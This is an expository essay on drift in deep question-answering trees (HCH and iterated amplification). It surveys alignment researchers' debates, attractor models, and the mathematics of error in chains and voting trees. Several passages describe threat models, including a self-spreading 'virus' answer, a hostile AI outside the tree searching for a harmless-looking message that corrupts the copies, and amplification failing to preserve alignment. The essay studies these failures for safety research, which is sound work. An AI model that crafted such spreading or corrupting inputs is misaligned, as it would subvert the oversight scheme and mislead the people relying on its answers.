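# What self-conversation and self-training in language models suggest about drift in deep question-answering trees

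## What a deep question-answering tree is and what drift in it would mean

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized process for answering questions. A person receives a question, thinks about it for a limited time, and may put smaller questions to exact copies of themselves. Each copy may do the same, which forms a tree where questions pass down and answers pass back up. AI safety researchers care about this tree because some proposed methods of training AI systems aim to approximate it, and a system that imitates a trustworthy tree might itself be trustworthy. It is unclear whether the answers would stay good as the tree grew very deep. Nobody can build such a tree, so most of the evidence has to come from processes that can be run, chiefly language models that converse with copies of themselves and models that learn from their own output.

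### One question, down the tree and back

The definition comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published elsewhere in January 2016). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Each Hugh is a node of the tree. He receives one question, can ask subquestions, and returns one answer.

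In a comment under the post, a reader called Vaniver worked through an example. Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he puts each to the machine as a separate question. The copy of Hugh who gets A is stuck too, so he asks about three further lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who gets Aa returns a proof. Suppose the copy working on Ab returns a disproof, and the one working on Ac reports that he got nowhere. The Hugh working on A reads these three replies and either writes up what he can conclude about A or sends out new subquestions. Suppose too that B and C were easy enough to settle directly. Hugh at the top then uses the reports on A, B and C to write his answer to the conjecture.

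Depth is the number of levels of subquestions below the top question, here 2. The branching factor is the maximum number of subquestions per node, here 3. This tree has seven nodes, and it would have thirteen if B and C had also needed three lemmas each. Information passes only up and down the tree, so the copy working on Aa can't see what the copy working on B is doing. As Vaniver pointed out, a large tree might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different branches.

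The process might never stop. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, objected that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh will also ask the machine, and so will the next one. This is right if Hugh passes on the question unchanged, because the chain of copies then goes on forever and none of them does any work. The recursion ends if each Hugh answers what he can and breaks up only what he can't, always into questions that are smaller in some definite sense. Circular dependencies (A needs B, B needs C, C needs A) would defeat this, and Vaniver suggested that Hugh pass down a record of the questions already asked, so that a copy can notice the loop.

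### Why anyone would want this

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude after thinking a question through much further than they could in practice. He explained the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. The right answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to many others. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on each crew member. Someone who could first learn their own best answer to every related question would be much better able to answer the original.

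The essay has a compact formal version. Write J(Q) for the machine's answer to Q, and R[Q, J] for the answer the person writes after a few days of work on Q with J available to consult. Then J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every question Q,

which is to say that further consultation changes nothing. (Whether this equation picks out one J, or lets in bad ones as well, is in dispute.) Chess shows the idea at its best. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks the machine about each position that results. The copies do likewise, and anyone who receives a checkmate simply reports it. So long as the person takes care that drawn games can't loop forever, the verdict is perfect, although no single copy ever looks more than one move ahead.

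Most questions don't divide so cleanly into smaller ones, and the quality of the answers depends on who is answering. Christiano conceded in the essay that a four-year-old who could consult any number of copies of themselves would still have nothing reasonable to say about political economy. In his 2018 post, he restricts the hope to humans who are "suitably prudent and wise" and acknowledges that this definition has plenty of problems.

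There are also questions that no amount of consultation can settle. One of Christiano's examples is the exact weight of Mars. If Hugh doesn't know it and can't measure it, consulting a billion copies of Hugh won't help. In the earlier essay, the person keeps all the normal tools and may write programs, run experiments or phone a friend. Each of these supplies an outside anchor, meaning information from outside the repeated process. A proof checker, fresh human data or a score on a task with known answers would also count. Much of the disagreement about deep trees comes from people imagining them with different numbers of anchors.

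### HCH has a fixed human, iterated amplification a changing model

HCH involves no learning. Every node is the same Hugh, with the same memories and time limit, and only the question differs. HCH is easy to confuse with the training method meant to approximate it, which does involve learning.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification. It starts with a human H and an untrained model X. H answers questions with the help of several copies of X, by choosing subquestions for them, reading their answers and composing a reply. At first the copies return noise, so H is effectively working alone. Training then adjusts X to predict the answers that H and the copies produced together. The improved X helps H give somewhat better answers, and X trains on those. *An overview of 11 proposals for building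 safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that relies on imitation, in which a model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), a human answering a question with access to M. Researchers often call the training step distillation, because it trains one fast model to do the work of a slow team.

If imitation were perfect, a model that imitates the lone human would behave like an HCH tree of depth 0. A model that imitates the human assisted by that first model would behave like a tree of depth 1, and each further round would add a level. Christiano and colleagues therefore hoped to approximate "an exponentially large team of copies of H" with a model that contains no tree.

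Imitation is imperfect, and in their experiments X was always less accurate than the team it was learning to imitate. Iterated amplification can therefore go wrong in a way that HCH can't, because each round of distillation may lose or distort something, and the next round builds on the damaged version. Experiments in which models retrain on their own output are relevant to the distillation step. Whether Hugh's reasoning holds up through many levels of delegation is a separate question that would remain even if every copy were perfect.

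### Drift, attractors and basins

Deep-tree drift is a systematic change in the quality or character of the tree's answers as depth grows, away from what the human would endorse. A carpenter who needs twenty equal boards can produce drift in an afternoon by marking each board from the one he has just cut, instead of from the first. Every pencil line lands a hair outside the edge, no single cut looks wrong, and the twentieth board is visibly too long. (A tape measure, which is an outside anchor, would have prevented it.)

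An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a repeated process approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom and rolls back there if nudged. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. The glossary entry *basin of attraction*, from the Santa Fe Institute, compares this set to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs toward the lowest point.

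Writers use "attractor" and "basin" differently enough to cause confusion. The mathematician Milnor's 1985 definition requires that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up in the attractor, and that no smaller closed set capture essentially the same starting points. Neither condition involves disturbances. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use "attractor-like basins" for the bounded regions where conversations end up, which are attractors in the older vocabulary.

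Drift can also occur without an attractor. The carpenter's boards would keep getting longer for as long as he kept cutting, without ever settling at a length. And an attractor may be benign. In the chess tree, correct verdicts at the bottom force correct verdicts all the way up, which is a desirable kind of stability. The worry about deep trees is specifically that they might have bad attractors with large basins.

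A conversation moves forward one turn at a time. In a tree, the corresponding steps are levels of depth, and things can go wrong in both directions. A question may lose its point as successive Hughs rephrase pieces of it on the way down, and the answers may degrade as successive Hughs summarize them on the way up.

At least three different things could make the answers worse with depth, and they call for different remedies.

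Random error can accumulate. If Hugh relies on ten subanswers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong subanswer spoils his conclusion, he will be wrong almost 10% of the time. The Hugh above him relies on ten conclusions like that one. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a toy task, where a model had to work out the effect of reshuffling a list the same way many times. The decomposer and model together were slightly less accurate on problems one level deeper than the model alone was on the shallower ones, because they needed several correct subanswers at once. The natural defence is redundancy, such as asking the same question three ways and comparing the answers. Christiano's earlier essay says the checking step has to remove errors faster than it introduces new ones, and his intuition was that a careful person could manage this.

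A bias can grow, and a vote among copies of one person won't remove it, because they all share that person's leanings. If Hugh is a little too fond of elegant arguments, every Hugh in the tree is too, and the vote will favour elegance. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) make the point in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that a language model's bias can be too small to matter in a single output but become large when each output is the input for the next. Christiano took this possibility seriously for his own method, and his list in *Prize for probable problems* of obstacles that might "totally kill" the approach includes kinds of error that amplification itself magnifies and that nobody can easily control.

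Content can also spread through a tree by persuading its readers to copy it, as a chain letter does. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagined a "virus" V, an answer that makes anyone who reads it give V as the answer to their own question, whatever that question was. He thought this extreme case unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions without reading anything that might infect him, and perhaps no text has this power over a careful reader. But he did think that harmful effects might spread through the tree without copying themselves exactly, particularly where nodes search through vast numbers of candidate answers and so risk finding one that is very persuasive and false. A node's average error rate is a poor measure of this danger, since one such answer might be enough if it spreads faster than the other nodes catch it.

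### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

A tree with branching factor 10 and depth 10 has 10 billion leaf nodes, which answer without asking further questions, and about 11 billion nodes in total. At one day of thought per node, a single question would take one person about 30 million years. Hiring billions of people wouldn't help much, because HCH requires copies of the same person. Rafael Harth noted in a comment on the HCH post that each human would also have to be frozen in time until the subtree below them had finished.

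People have guesses instead. Under the same post, a reader called cousin_it asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each. (If the ten levels include the top one, this tree has a billion leaves.) Christiano's rough estimate was that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes could also pass around pointers to other material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Neither of them had an obvious way to settle the question.

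If a language model takes Hugh's place, nobody has to be frozen, but each question still requires 11 billion model calls. Measuring drift would be difficult even with cheaper computing, because drift means movement away from what the human would endorse, and nobody has the endorsed answer to a question hard enough to need a deep tree.

So researchers look at other processes with the same worrying feature, that a system's output repeatedly becomes its own input. In self-interaction, two instances of one model talk to each other. Ko and Geiping ran such conversations for 20 turns, and the best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4. In a transmission chain, each participant sees only the previous one's text, as in the game of telephone. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with unchanging models. Recursive self-training replaces the model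 at every step, and its known risk is model collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear. Recursive decomposition is the process most similar to HCH. It uses a small tree that is actually run, usually with a model or a program at the nodes.

| Set-up | What passes from step to step | What stays fixed | Where an outside anchor can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interaction | The conversation so far | The model and its instructions | A human or a tool that joins the conversation; often nowhere after the opening message |
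| Transmission chain | The latest text only | The model (or kind of participant) and the task | A fresh look at the original text, if the design allows one |
| Recursive self-training | Training data produced by the previous model | The training procedure; the model itself changes | Human data mixed into each generation |
| Recursive decomposition | Subquestions down, answers up | The model or program at the nodes, unless it trains between rounds | Source documents, tools, and basic questions with guaranteed correct answers |
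| HCH | Subquestions down, answers up | The human, with the same memories and time limit at every node | Experiments, programs and other tools, if the nodes may use them |

A step late in a conversation sees much more history than a step deep in the tree. By turn 20, a model is reading nineteen turns of its own style, and that alone may keep it writing the same way. A Hugh ten levels down has read only one question. This protects him from any mood that has built up in the tree, but it also means he can't tell whether the question still serves the first Hugh's purpose.

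## Arguments that a deep tree of humans has attractors

AI safety researchers debated, mostly in comment threads, whether HCH has attractors, and they generally acknowledged that they had no data. Some argued that a deep tree could settle into strange but self-consistent answers, or into moods and habits of thought that each Hugh picks up from the last. Others argued that a group of careful people doesn't necessarily make a careful organization.

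### More than one machine might fit the definition

The reader cousin_it pointed out that many machines might satisfy the equation J(Q) = R[Q, J]. One might always return a "universal answer" that spreads the way Christiano's virus V would. Another might irrationally answer that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof, and every Hugh who asks would hear this from his copy and pass it on. Cousin_it also asked whether an approximation to HCH would find the right solution, since nobody is going to build HCH itself.

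The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner introduced his thoughts on HCH with a scene from Harry Potter fan fiction that shows how this could happen to a careful person. Harry wants to factor 181,429 and has a device for travelling back in time. He plans to read a note from his future self and multiply the two numbers on it. If the product is right, he will send the same numbers back, and if it's wrong, he will send back the next pair on his list. Only a note with the correct factors, 397 and 457, should survive this loop unchanged. But the note he finds reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting. This frightens Harry so much that he copies it, in shaky handwriting, and sends it back, which creates a loop just as consistent as the one he wanted.

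Christiano replied that HCH has no unique solution when the questions aren't well-founded. Questions are well-founded if every chain of subquestions eventually reaches one that Hugh answers by himself. If the questions are well-founded and Hugh always reacts the same way to the same input, any two machines that satisfy the equation must agree. They agree on every question Hugh answers alone, because he never consults them. They then agree on every question whose subquestions are all of that kind, because Hugh gets the same replies from either machine. The same reasoning applies at each higher level.

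Without well-foundedness, the argument has no starting point. Suppose Hugh decides whether lemma A is true only by checking lemma B, and decides whether B is true only by checking A. Then "both true" and "both false" each satisfy the equation. Christiano wrote that if there is a bad solution, someone needs to do the work of ruling it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

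I think of the universal answer as two separate worries, and well-foundedness deals with only one of them.

Nobody composes the note in Harry's loop. In a tree that ends, however, someone has to write every text, and the Hughs at the bottom haven't read any answers that could pass the universal answer to them. So some Hugh has to write it unprompted, or find it in a search, before it can spread. After that, well-founded questions don't stop it from spreading, and the tree's solution can be bad even if it is unique.

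A commenter on Steiner's post suggested a tidier way to think about the solutions, using a giant lookup table with a reply to every possible message shorter than 10 kilobytes. Hugh sits in a box with one message, consults the table as often as he likes, and writes down his answer. Doing this for every message produces a new table, and the solutions of HCH are the tables that come out unchanged. There are finitely many tables, so repeating the operation must eventually lead to a cycle, although with more than 10^21,000 possible messages this could take extremely long. The cycle could also contain two or more tables, in which case a tree with 100 levels and one with 101 might disagree, and adding the same number of levels to both might never make them agree.

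One idea in the same discussion was to train each round on a random mix of several earlier rounds. This would probably make the process settle into a stationary distribution, where each table appears with a fixed long-run frequency. But even a table that has stopped changing can contain circular questions. In Steiner's example, Hughs answer questions about malaria vaccines by asking about antimalarial drugs, and answer questions about antimalarial drugs by asking about malaria vaccines.

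Steiner replied that he was interested in properties that pass from the answers a person reads into the answer that person writes, not in exact fixed points. For example, the answers in a stable table could all be gloomy even if no two were the same.

### Moods, framings and habits

Steiner imagined a Hugh with about two weeks per question, running on a large but finite computer, so the tree always ends. He defined an attractor as a set of texts, small compared with all possible texts, such that a person who reads one text in the set writes another in it. His main example was very sad text, which might reliably lead its reader to write very sad text too. He also considered a virtuous cycle in which well-thought-out answers support more well-thought-out answers.

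The definition works best for questions passed down the tree. Until Hugh gets his first reply, the only new thing he has read is the question he was given, so the first question he asks depends only on that one. The sequence of first questions down the tree is therefore a simple repeated process. It has to end with a Hugh who asks nothing, but every question before that can be sad.

Answers passed up the tree are harder to analyze, because Hugh reads them alongside his own question. Steiner thought it almost certain that no small set of answers would reproduce itself regardless of the question. He therefore loosened the definition to a "probable attractor", a set of texts that leads back to itself with high probability. If each level has a 90% chance of passing on a mood, for example, the mood lasts ten levels on average. It could last forever if the chance of losing it shrinks quickly enough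 from level to level. Steiner couldn't decide whether probable attractors should be common or rare, because either could seem obvious depending on how he posed the mathematical question.

His guesses about what they might look like in people were quite ordinary:

- A way of framing a problem, which a person would keep using once prompted with it, even though a different prompt would have led them to a different framing.
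- An idea that spreads through normal reasoning, such as a convincing argument for working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem.
- An emotional tone or a style of writing. (Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on an "emotional" game of telephone.)
- Something that people pass on against their better judgment, such as an irresistible joke or a seductive conspiracy theory.

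Most of these attractors aren't bad in themselves. Steiner's concern was that whatever survives many handovers does so because of human psychology, and there is no particular reason for it to also be good reasoning. Good answers to different questions have little in common, so he saw no reason to expect a single "good reasoning" attractor containing them all.

This last step seems weaker than the rest. Good answers differ in content, but habits such as showing one's working, stating doubts and checking a subanswer before using it apply to almost any question. If sadness can spread independently of the topic, carefulness presumably can too. Steiner's own virtuous cycle is an example. Which habits spread more easily is an empirical question that his argument doesn't settle.

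He was clearer about when attractors would matter. The tree has to be deep compared with the number of steps it takes to converge, and the attractors have to be few and large. If there were an enormous number of tiny ones, describing the tree in terms of attractors would be pointless. The depth condition is hard to meet in a bushy tree. With ten subquestions per node, a tree is already enormous at ten levels, so a mood that takes fifty levels to build up would never appear in one that anyone could plausibly run. It could appear in a narrow tree, or in an idealized tree with no size limit.

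Steiner also thought attractors would make it harder for Hugh to use the tree to open a closed mind. Suppose Hugh is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about a philosophical question, and so is every copy of him at the start. He could ask the tree to search widely for arguments that might change his mind, but the arguments most likely to reach him are the ones that spread easily, which may not be the true ones. Steiner concluded that HCH would depend heavily on "philosophical luck", meaning roughly the outlook Hugh happened to start with.

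### Is this any worse than ordinary research?

One commenter replied that human researchers also build on what they wrote yesterday. If a reliable imitation of them would end up in a strange attractor, then so would the researchers, and nobody has a better option.

Steiner agreed that a human life can be seen as a process with probable attractors, but he thought HCH differed in important ways. It is a psychological monoculture, where every reader has the same weaknesses as every writer. In an ordinary research group, an argument that captivates one person will probably bore someone else. He expected the monoculture to make attractors weirder and longer-lived, with larger basins. HCH also forces everything through short messages, whereas a person wakes up with nearly all of yesterday's memories. And each message is supposed to be an "answer", which isn't required of the state of mind a person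 carries into the next day.

The commenter suggested a way around the last difference. Someone asks Hugh for the most useful thoughts he can produce in a million iterations. Hugh asks his copy for the most useful thoughts from 999,999 iterations, studies the reply, and spends the rest of his time improving it. The last copy in line just thinks. Learning earlier results from text takes time, but longer sessions would help. To address the monoculture, the tree could use a community of researchers at each node instead of one person.

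The community would presumably help. The million iterations are riskier, because they turn the tree into a transmission chain a million steps long, with a single path from bottom to top. A chain that long easily meets Steiner's depth condition. Whether it improves or decays depends on whether each Hugh corrects more than he distorts, which is still in dispute.

### Why a brainwashing text is a poor candidate

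A philosophy PhD student writing about HCH compared its dangers to adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to make a machine learning model fail. For instance, a model that finds tumours in X-rays may rely on the tint of one hospital's machine, and anyone who knows this can change its diagnoses by adjusting the colours. The student worried that some questions might make Hugh fail in a similar way, perhaps by containing a powerful ideological argument, or a valid proof that copies of him would be tortured unless he answered in a certain way.

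Steiner thought attractors were a better comparison than adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are nearly impossible to eliminate, but they probably won't turn up unless something powerful is searching for them. Attractors are easier to eliminate, since changing the set-up may remove them, but a tree can reach them without an adversary because ordinary human tendencies move it towards them with each handover.

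For a pattern to be an attractor, the next person's normal reactions have to pull a text back when it strays a little. Steiner's counterexample was a highly optimized pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into passing it on. If a viewer reproduces it slightly wrong, the new pattern probably does nothing, and the process stops. Sad text is much sturdier, because a clumsy paraphrase of a sad letter is still sad. Steiner therefore expected the big attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. The student, who had been picturing texts that work like the flashing lights, said this changed his mind considerably.

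The criterion also counts against cousin_it's universal answer, at least if the answer's power depends on its exact wording. A Hugh who summarizes the replies he gets would change the wording and break the answer. This protection disappears if the nodes can pass pointers to documents, as Christiano wanted for harder problems, because a pointer leads to the original text, with no copying errors.

The reassurance is also limited because adversaries may exist, either outside the tree or within it. Another commenter suggested that a hostile AI outside the tree could search for a harmless-looking message that would cause trouble once the Hughs started working on it. The student conceded that he had assumed no such AI had access to the tree. The tree could also produce its own adversary if its nodes search through huge numbers of candidate answers, as Christiano had feared.

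One proposed defence is to limit the length of messages between nodes. Christiano estimated that messages are guaranteed to be safe only up to about six common words. A limit that short might well exclude a manifesto, but it would still allow different framings of the same question. "How risky is this new drug?" and "How promising is this new drug?" are both six words long, and they could send a whole subtree in different directions. Shorter messages also mean dividing the work among more Hughs. If some of the extra Hughs are on the path to the top, a framing has more steps in which to take hold.

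### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not be well-intentioned. This objection doesn't depend on attractors. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols to produce sensible Chinese replies. Searle used the story to argue about understanding, but Yudkowsky pointed out that if the conversation is about ordering dinner, the man has no way to express his own taste in food. By the same reasoning, a kind and honest Hugh can't steer a computation he doesn't understand.

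His test case was a group of people who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and have only one day each. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. If each person just follows steps they don't understand, the group might succeed, but their good character wouldn't influence what they built.

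*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also lists, as one of the key assumptions of iterated amplification, that the amplifying step robustly preserves alignment. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever output wins the most approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them without introducing such pressures, and repeat. He also claimed that a group can divide up any knowledge that someone can write down formally, including calculus, and that intuition is mainly a shortcut.

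Another participant doubted that the knowledge needed for creative scientific work would divide so easily. A scientist might need a week to absorb what the others had found, then vanish before adding anything. The replacement would have to start by reading too.

Yudkowsky's second example is closer to drift. Suppose a neural network plays Go a bit better the longer it runs, and someone trains a new network to reach the old one's final output immediately, runs that one for longer, and repeats the process. If nothing outside the network scores the moves, the only measure of its play is the evaluation it converges to. AlphaGo avoided this because the rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside measure. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he expected that humans would eventually converge to good enough answers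 even with short individual time limits. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable relying on a civilization of long-lived Christianos, but much less comfortable relying on people who each get a day.

### A misunderstanding at the top

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, compared HCH to a bureaucracy. He had worked in and around bureaucracies, and he thought people misjudge why they fail. In his view, most of the staff mean well, but good ways of splitting a problem are scarce, and it's hard to recognize a good answer in an unfamiliar field. If Hugh can't distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fake, he probably can't identify someone who can, either.

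He was especially worried about the first handover. If the person at the top fails to convey what they want, nobody below can correct it, because only that person knows what they meant. Writing the question in English already replaces the real problem with an approximation. Software developers often run into this when a manager explains a project in detail and the team still builds the wrong thing.

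A commenter defended the tree by arguing that HCH doesn't have to be efficient and could spend more than 99% of its effort on robustness. Hugh could forward the original question unaltered to many teams, have other teams criticize their work, and tell everyone to ask about ambiguities. Each node could also receive a pointer to its parent's question for context. If Hugh was careful, the commenter saw no strong reason to expect the tree to return a wrong answer rather than an admission that it had reached its limits.

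Wentworth replied that all of this depends on Hugh knowing which safeguards to ask for, and that watching the tree work wouldn't reveal any he had overlooked. The commenter agreed that nobody could list every safeguard in advance, and said this was the reason for using a human. They still disagreed about whether a hand-picked team with access to HCH would discover the missing safeguards.

Redundancy has the same weakness here as a vote among copies of one person, and a misleading question would reach every team. Passing the context along helps if somebody wrote down the relevant context.

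In a discussion of imperfect models of humans, one researcher worried that recursion would amplify a model's flaws. Another replied that it might be all right as long as the model wasn't overconfident about its own accuracy. Uncertainty would then compound instead of error. A deep tree of this kind would often answer "I don't know", which is safe but not very useful. Each level would also have to pass its doubts up to the next, and caveats are easy to drop when summarizing.

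### What an experiment could check

If a question has only one consistent answer, the answers shouldn't depend on anything below the point where the chains of subquestions end. An experimenter could test this by putting junk below that point and checking whether the top answer changes. To test for the universal answer, the experimenter could plant a suspicious text among several honest subanswers and count how often a reader passes it on, both word for word and after paraphrasing.

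Steiner's account predicts that processes started from very different texts will converge on a small number of endpoints, in fewer steps than the tree has levels. Small disturbances should fade. If he is right about the monoculture, copies of one participant should also get stuck more often, and for longer, than a mixed group. Many unrelated endpoints, or convergence that takes hundreds of steps, would be evidence against his account.

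Christiano wanted to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. Good candidates would be problems that one participant could solve with plenty of time but couldn't understand within a single node's limit. Yudkowsky's objection suggests that a team of short-lived nodes will either stall on these problems or succeed in a way none of them can check.

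To test Wentworth's claim, someone could write a question with two natural readings and keep the intended one secret. If he is right, the teams should agree on the wrong reading fairly often, however many teams there are. The hope about compounding uncertainty is the easiest to measure. If it holds, the tree's stated confidence should fall at least as fast as its accuracy as the tree gets deeper.

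## The mathematics of drift in chains and trees

Whether a long line of Hughs improves or ruins an answer depends on how often each Hugh goes wrong and how often he recovers. In a simple model, every answer is either good or bad, and each Hugh asks only one subquestion, so the tree is a chain. A Hugh who reads a good subanswer returns a bad answer with probability a, and one who reads a bad subanswer returns a good answer with probability b, the return rate.

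### Two chains that look alike at first

If a share x of the answers at one level is bad, the share one level up is

x' = (1 − x)a + x(1 − b).

The first term covers good answers that go bad, and the second covers bad answers that stay bad. The share stops changing when these flows balance, so that (1 − x)a = xb, which gives

x = a/(a + b).

The long-run share of bad answers depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both were a hundred times smaller, the share would be the same, but the chain would take about a hundred times as many levels to reach it. If b is zero, as with Christiano's imagined virus, every answer eventually goes bad, however small a is.

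The table gives two examples with invented numbers. In both, a is 0.02 and the Hugh at the bottom always answers well. In the sticky chain b is 0.005, so a bad answer lasts 200 levels on average. In the forgiving chain b is 0.18, so a bad answer lasts between five and six levels on average.

| Depth | Bad answers, sticky chain (b = 0.005) | Bad answers, forgiving chain (b = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
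| 3 | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 42.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Limit | 80% | 10% |

At depth 3 the two chains are almost indistinguishable. An experimenter would need more than 8,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The return rate b matters only once there are bad answers to return from, and there are very few near the start. The share of bad answers at depth 3 is 3a − 3a(a + b) + a(a + b)², where b appears only in products with a, so a shallow test that starts from good answers mostly measures a.

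Planting a bad answer at the bottom and checking whether the error survives works much better. After three levels the answer would still be bad 98.5% of the time in the sticky chain and 56% of the time in the forgiving one, so about twenty runs of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. The planted answer should resemble Hugh's own mistakes, because if it's easier to spot than those, the test will overestimate b.

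The distance to the limit is multiplied by 1 − a − b at each level, so it halves every 27 levels in the sticky chain and every 3 levels in the forgiving one. These half-lives quantify Steiner's condition that a tree must be deep compared with its convergence time.

Outside anchors work by raising the return rate. Suppose one Hugh in ten, chosen at random, can look up the correct answer in a reliable source, and the rest are unchanged. In the sticky chain, a falls slightly to 0.018, while b rises from 0.005 to about 0.105. The long-run share of bad answers drops from 80% to about 15%.

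The model uses the same a and b at every level. This is a simplification even for identical Hughs, because questions near the top are probably harder than those near the bottom.

### Chains that end at the learner's own leanings

The limit of a chain is sometimes easy to describe even when the chain has many possible states. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a theorem that describes the limit of iterated learning. Each learner sees some data, infers which hypothesis produced them, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner. Here the data are utterances and the hypotheses are languages.

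Each learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability they give to hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, they use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior probability,

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d),

and sample a hypothesis, which means that they pick each one with its posterior probability. The theorem is that as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h converges to the prior P(h). The data that started the chain eventually make no difference.

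To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data they generate then follow P(d), the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The next learner picks h with probability P(d|h)P(h)/P(d), and averaging this over the data gives

Σ P(d) × P(d|h)P(h)/P(d) = P(h) × Σ P(d|h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The P(d) terms cancel, and the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. The rest of the proof is a standard result about Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one. If a finite chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle in a fixed rhythm, it converges to a single stationary distribution from every starting point.

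Griffiths and Kalish also worked through a case with two languages. The learners initially favour language 1 by 60% to 40%, the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and each learner hears one utterance. Their formulas give a 36% chance per step of switching from language 2 to language 1, and a 24% chance of switching back. This is the two-state chain again, so the long-run probability of language 1 is 36/(36 + 24), or 60%, which matches the learners' initial preference.

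The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. With the same numbers, language 1 ends up with 95% of the chain, and it would do so even if the learners' initial preference for it were 51% or 90%. So a chain of learners who each pass on their best guess can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. The exact limit in this case depends on how much the languages overlap and how noisy the speakers are, and no simple formula covers the general case.

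Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners sample, passing more data to each learner slows convergence but doesn't change what the chain converges to. When learners maximize, more data can change the end result, because learners sometimes receive strong evidence for an unlikely language.

The theorem assumes that all learners share a prior and produce data the same way, that they know how speakers of each language produce utterances, and that each learns only from the previous learner's data. HCH satisfies the identical-learner assumption better than any human society could. We could apply the theorem by treating the text of a question as the data and Hugh's idea of what the person at the top wants as the hypothesis. After enough rephrasing, the Hughs at the bottom would be working on whatever Hugh would have guessed without reading the question.

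The model fits Hugh's case only loosely, because he usually means to ask something different from what he was asked, he may not sample, and any tools he has bring in outside information. When the world also shapes the data, the limit depends on the world as well as on the prior. The prior isn't necessarily bad. Griffiths and Kalish treat it as a summary of everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, which for a prudent person could include good habits.

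Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction in an experiment with human participants. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply the theory to language models that train on their own output. They retrain the same base model at each generation to keep its prior fixed, and they cite work suggesting that non-Bayesian learners behave in broadly similar ways. They call the link a structural correspondence, which is weaker than a proof that the theorem covers such models.

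### What a vote of three adds

A branching tree lets Hugh ask for the same thing more than once. Suppose he has a yes-or-no question, gets three independent answers, each wrong with probability x, and takes the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two answers are wrong, which has probability 3x²(1 − x), or if all three are, which has probability x³. Together these make 3x² − 2x³. Suppose also that Hugh himself slips with probability e and reports the opposite of the majority. His own error rate is then

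x' = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

With e = 5% and a perfect bottom level, the error is 5% at depth 1, rises to 5.8% at depth 3, and settles at 5.9%. Even if the bottom answers are wrong 40% of the time, nine levels of voting bring the error down to about 6%.

The vote helps only while answers are right more than half the time. If the bottom answers are wrong 60% of the time, the same recursion raises the error rate to about 94%. The error rate in this tree has two attractors, and the boundary between their basins is at 50%.

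Both attractors vanish if Hugh is too careless. The recursion has a steady state at 50%, and two more at

x = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))),

which exist only when e is below 1/6. At or above that value, the error goes to 50% from any starting point between 0 and 1, and the top answer is a coin toss. With e = 20%, it is about 30% at depth 3 and 42% at depth 10.

This recursion comes from John von Neumann. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), he asked how a machine built from unreliable parts could still compute reliably. He distinguished the case where a component's three inputs should all agree, so that a vote can correct them, from the general case, where they carry different information and errors add up. If Hugh needs three different lemmas and each must be right, a tree of depth 3 has 40 nodes that must all succeed. At a 5% error rate per node, all 40 succeed only 13% of the time.

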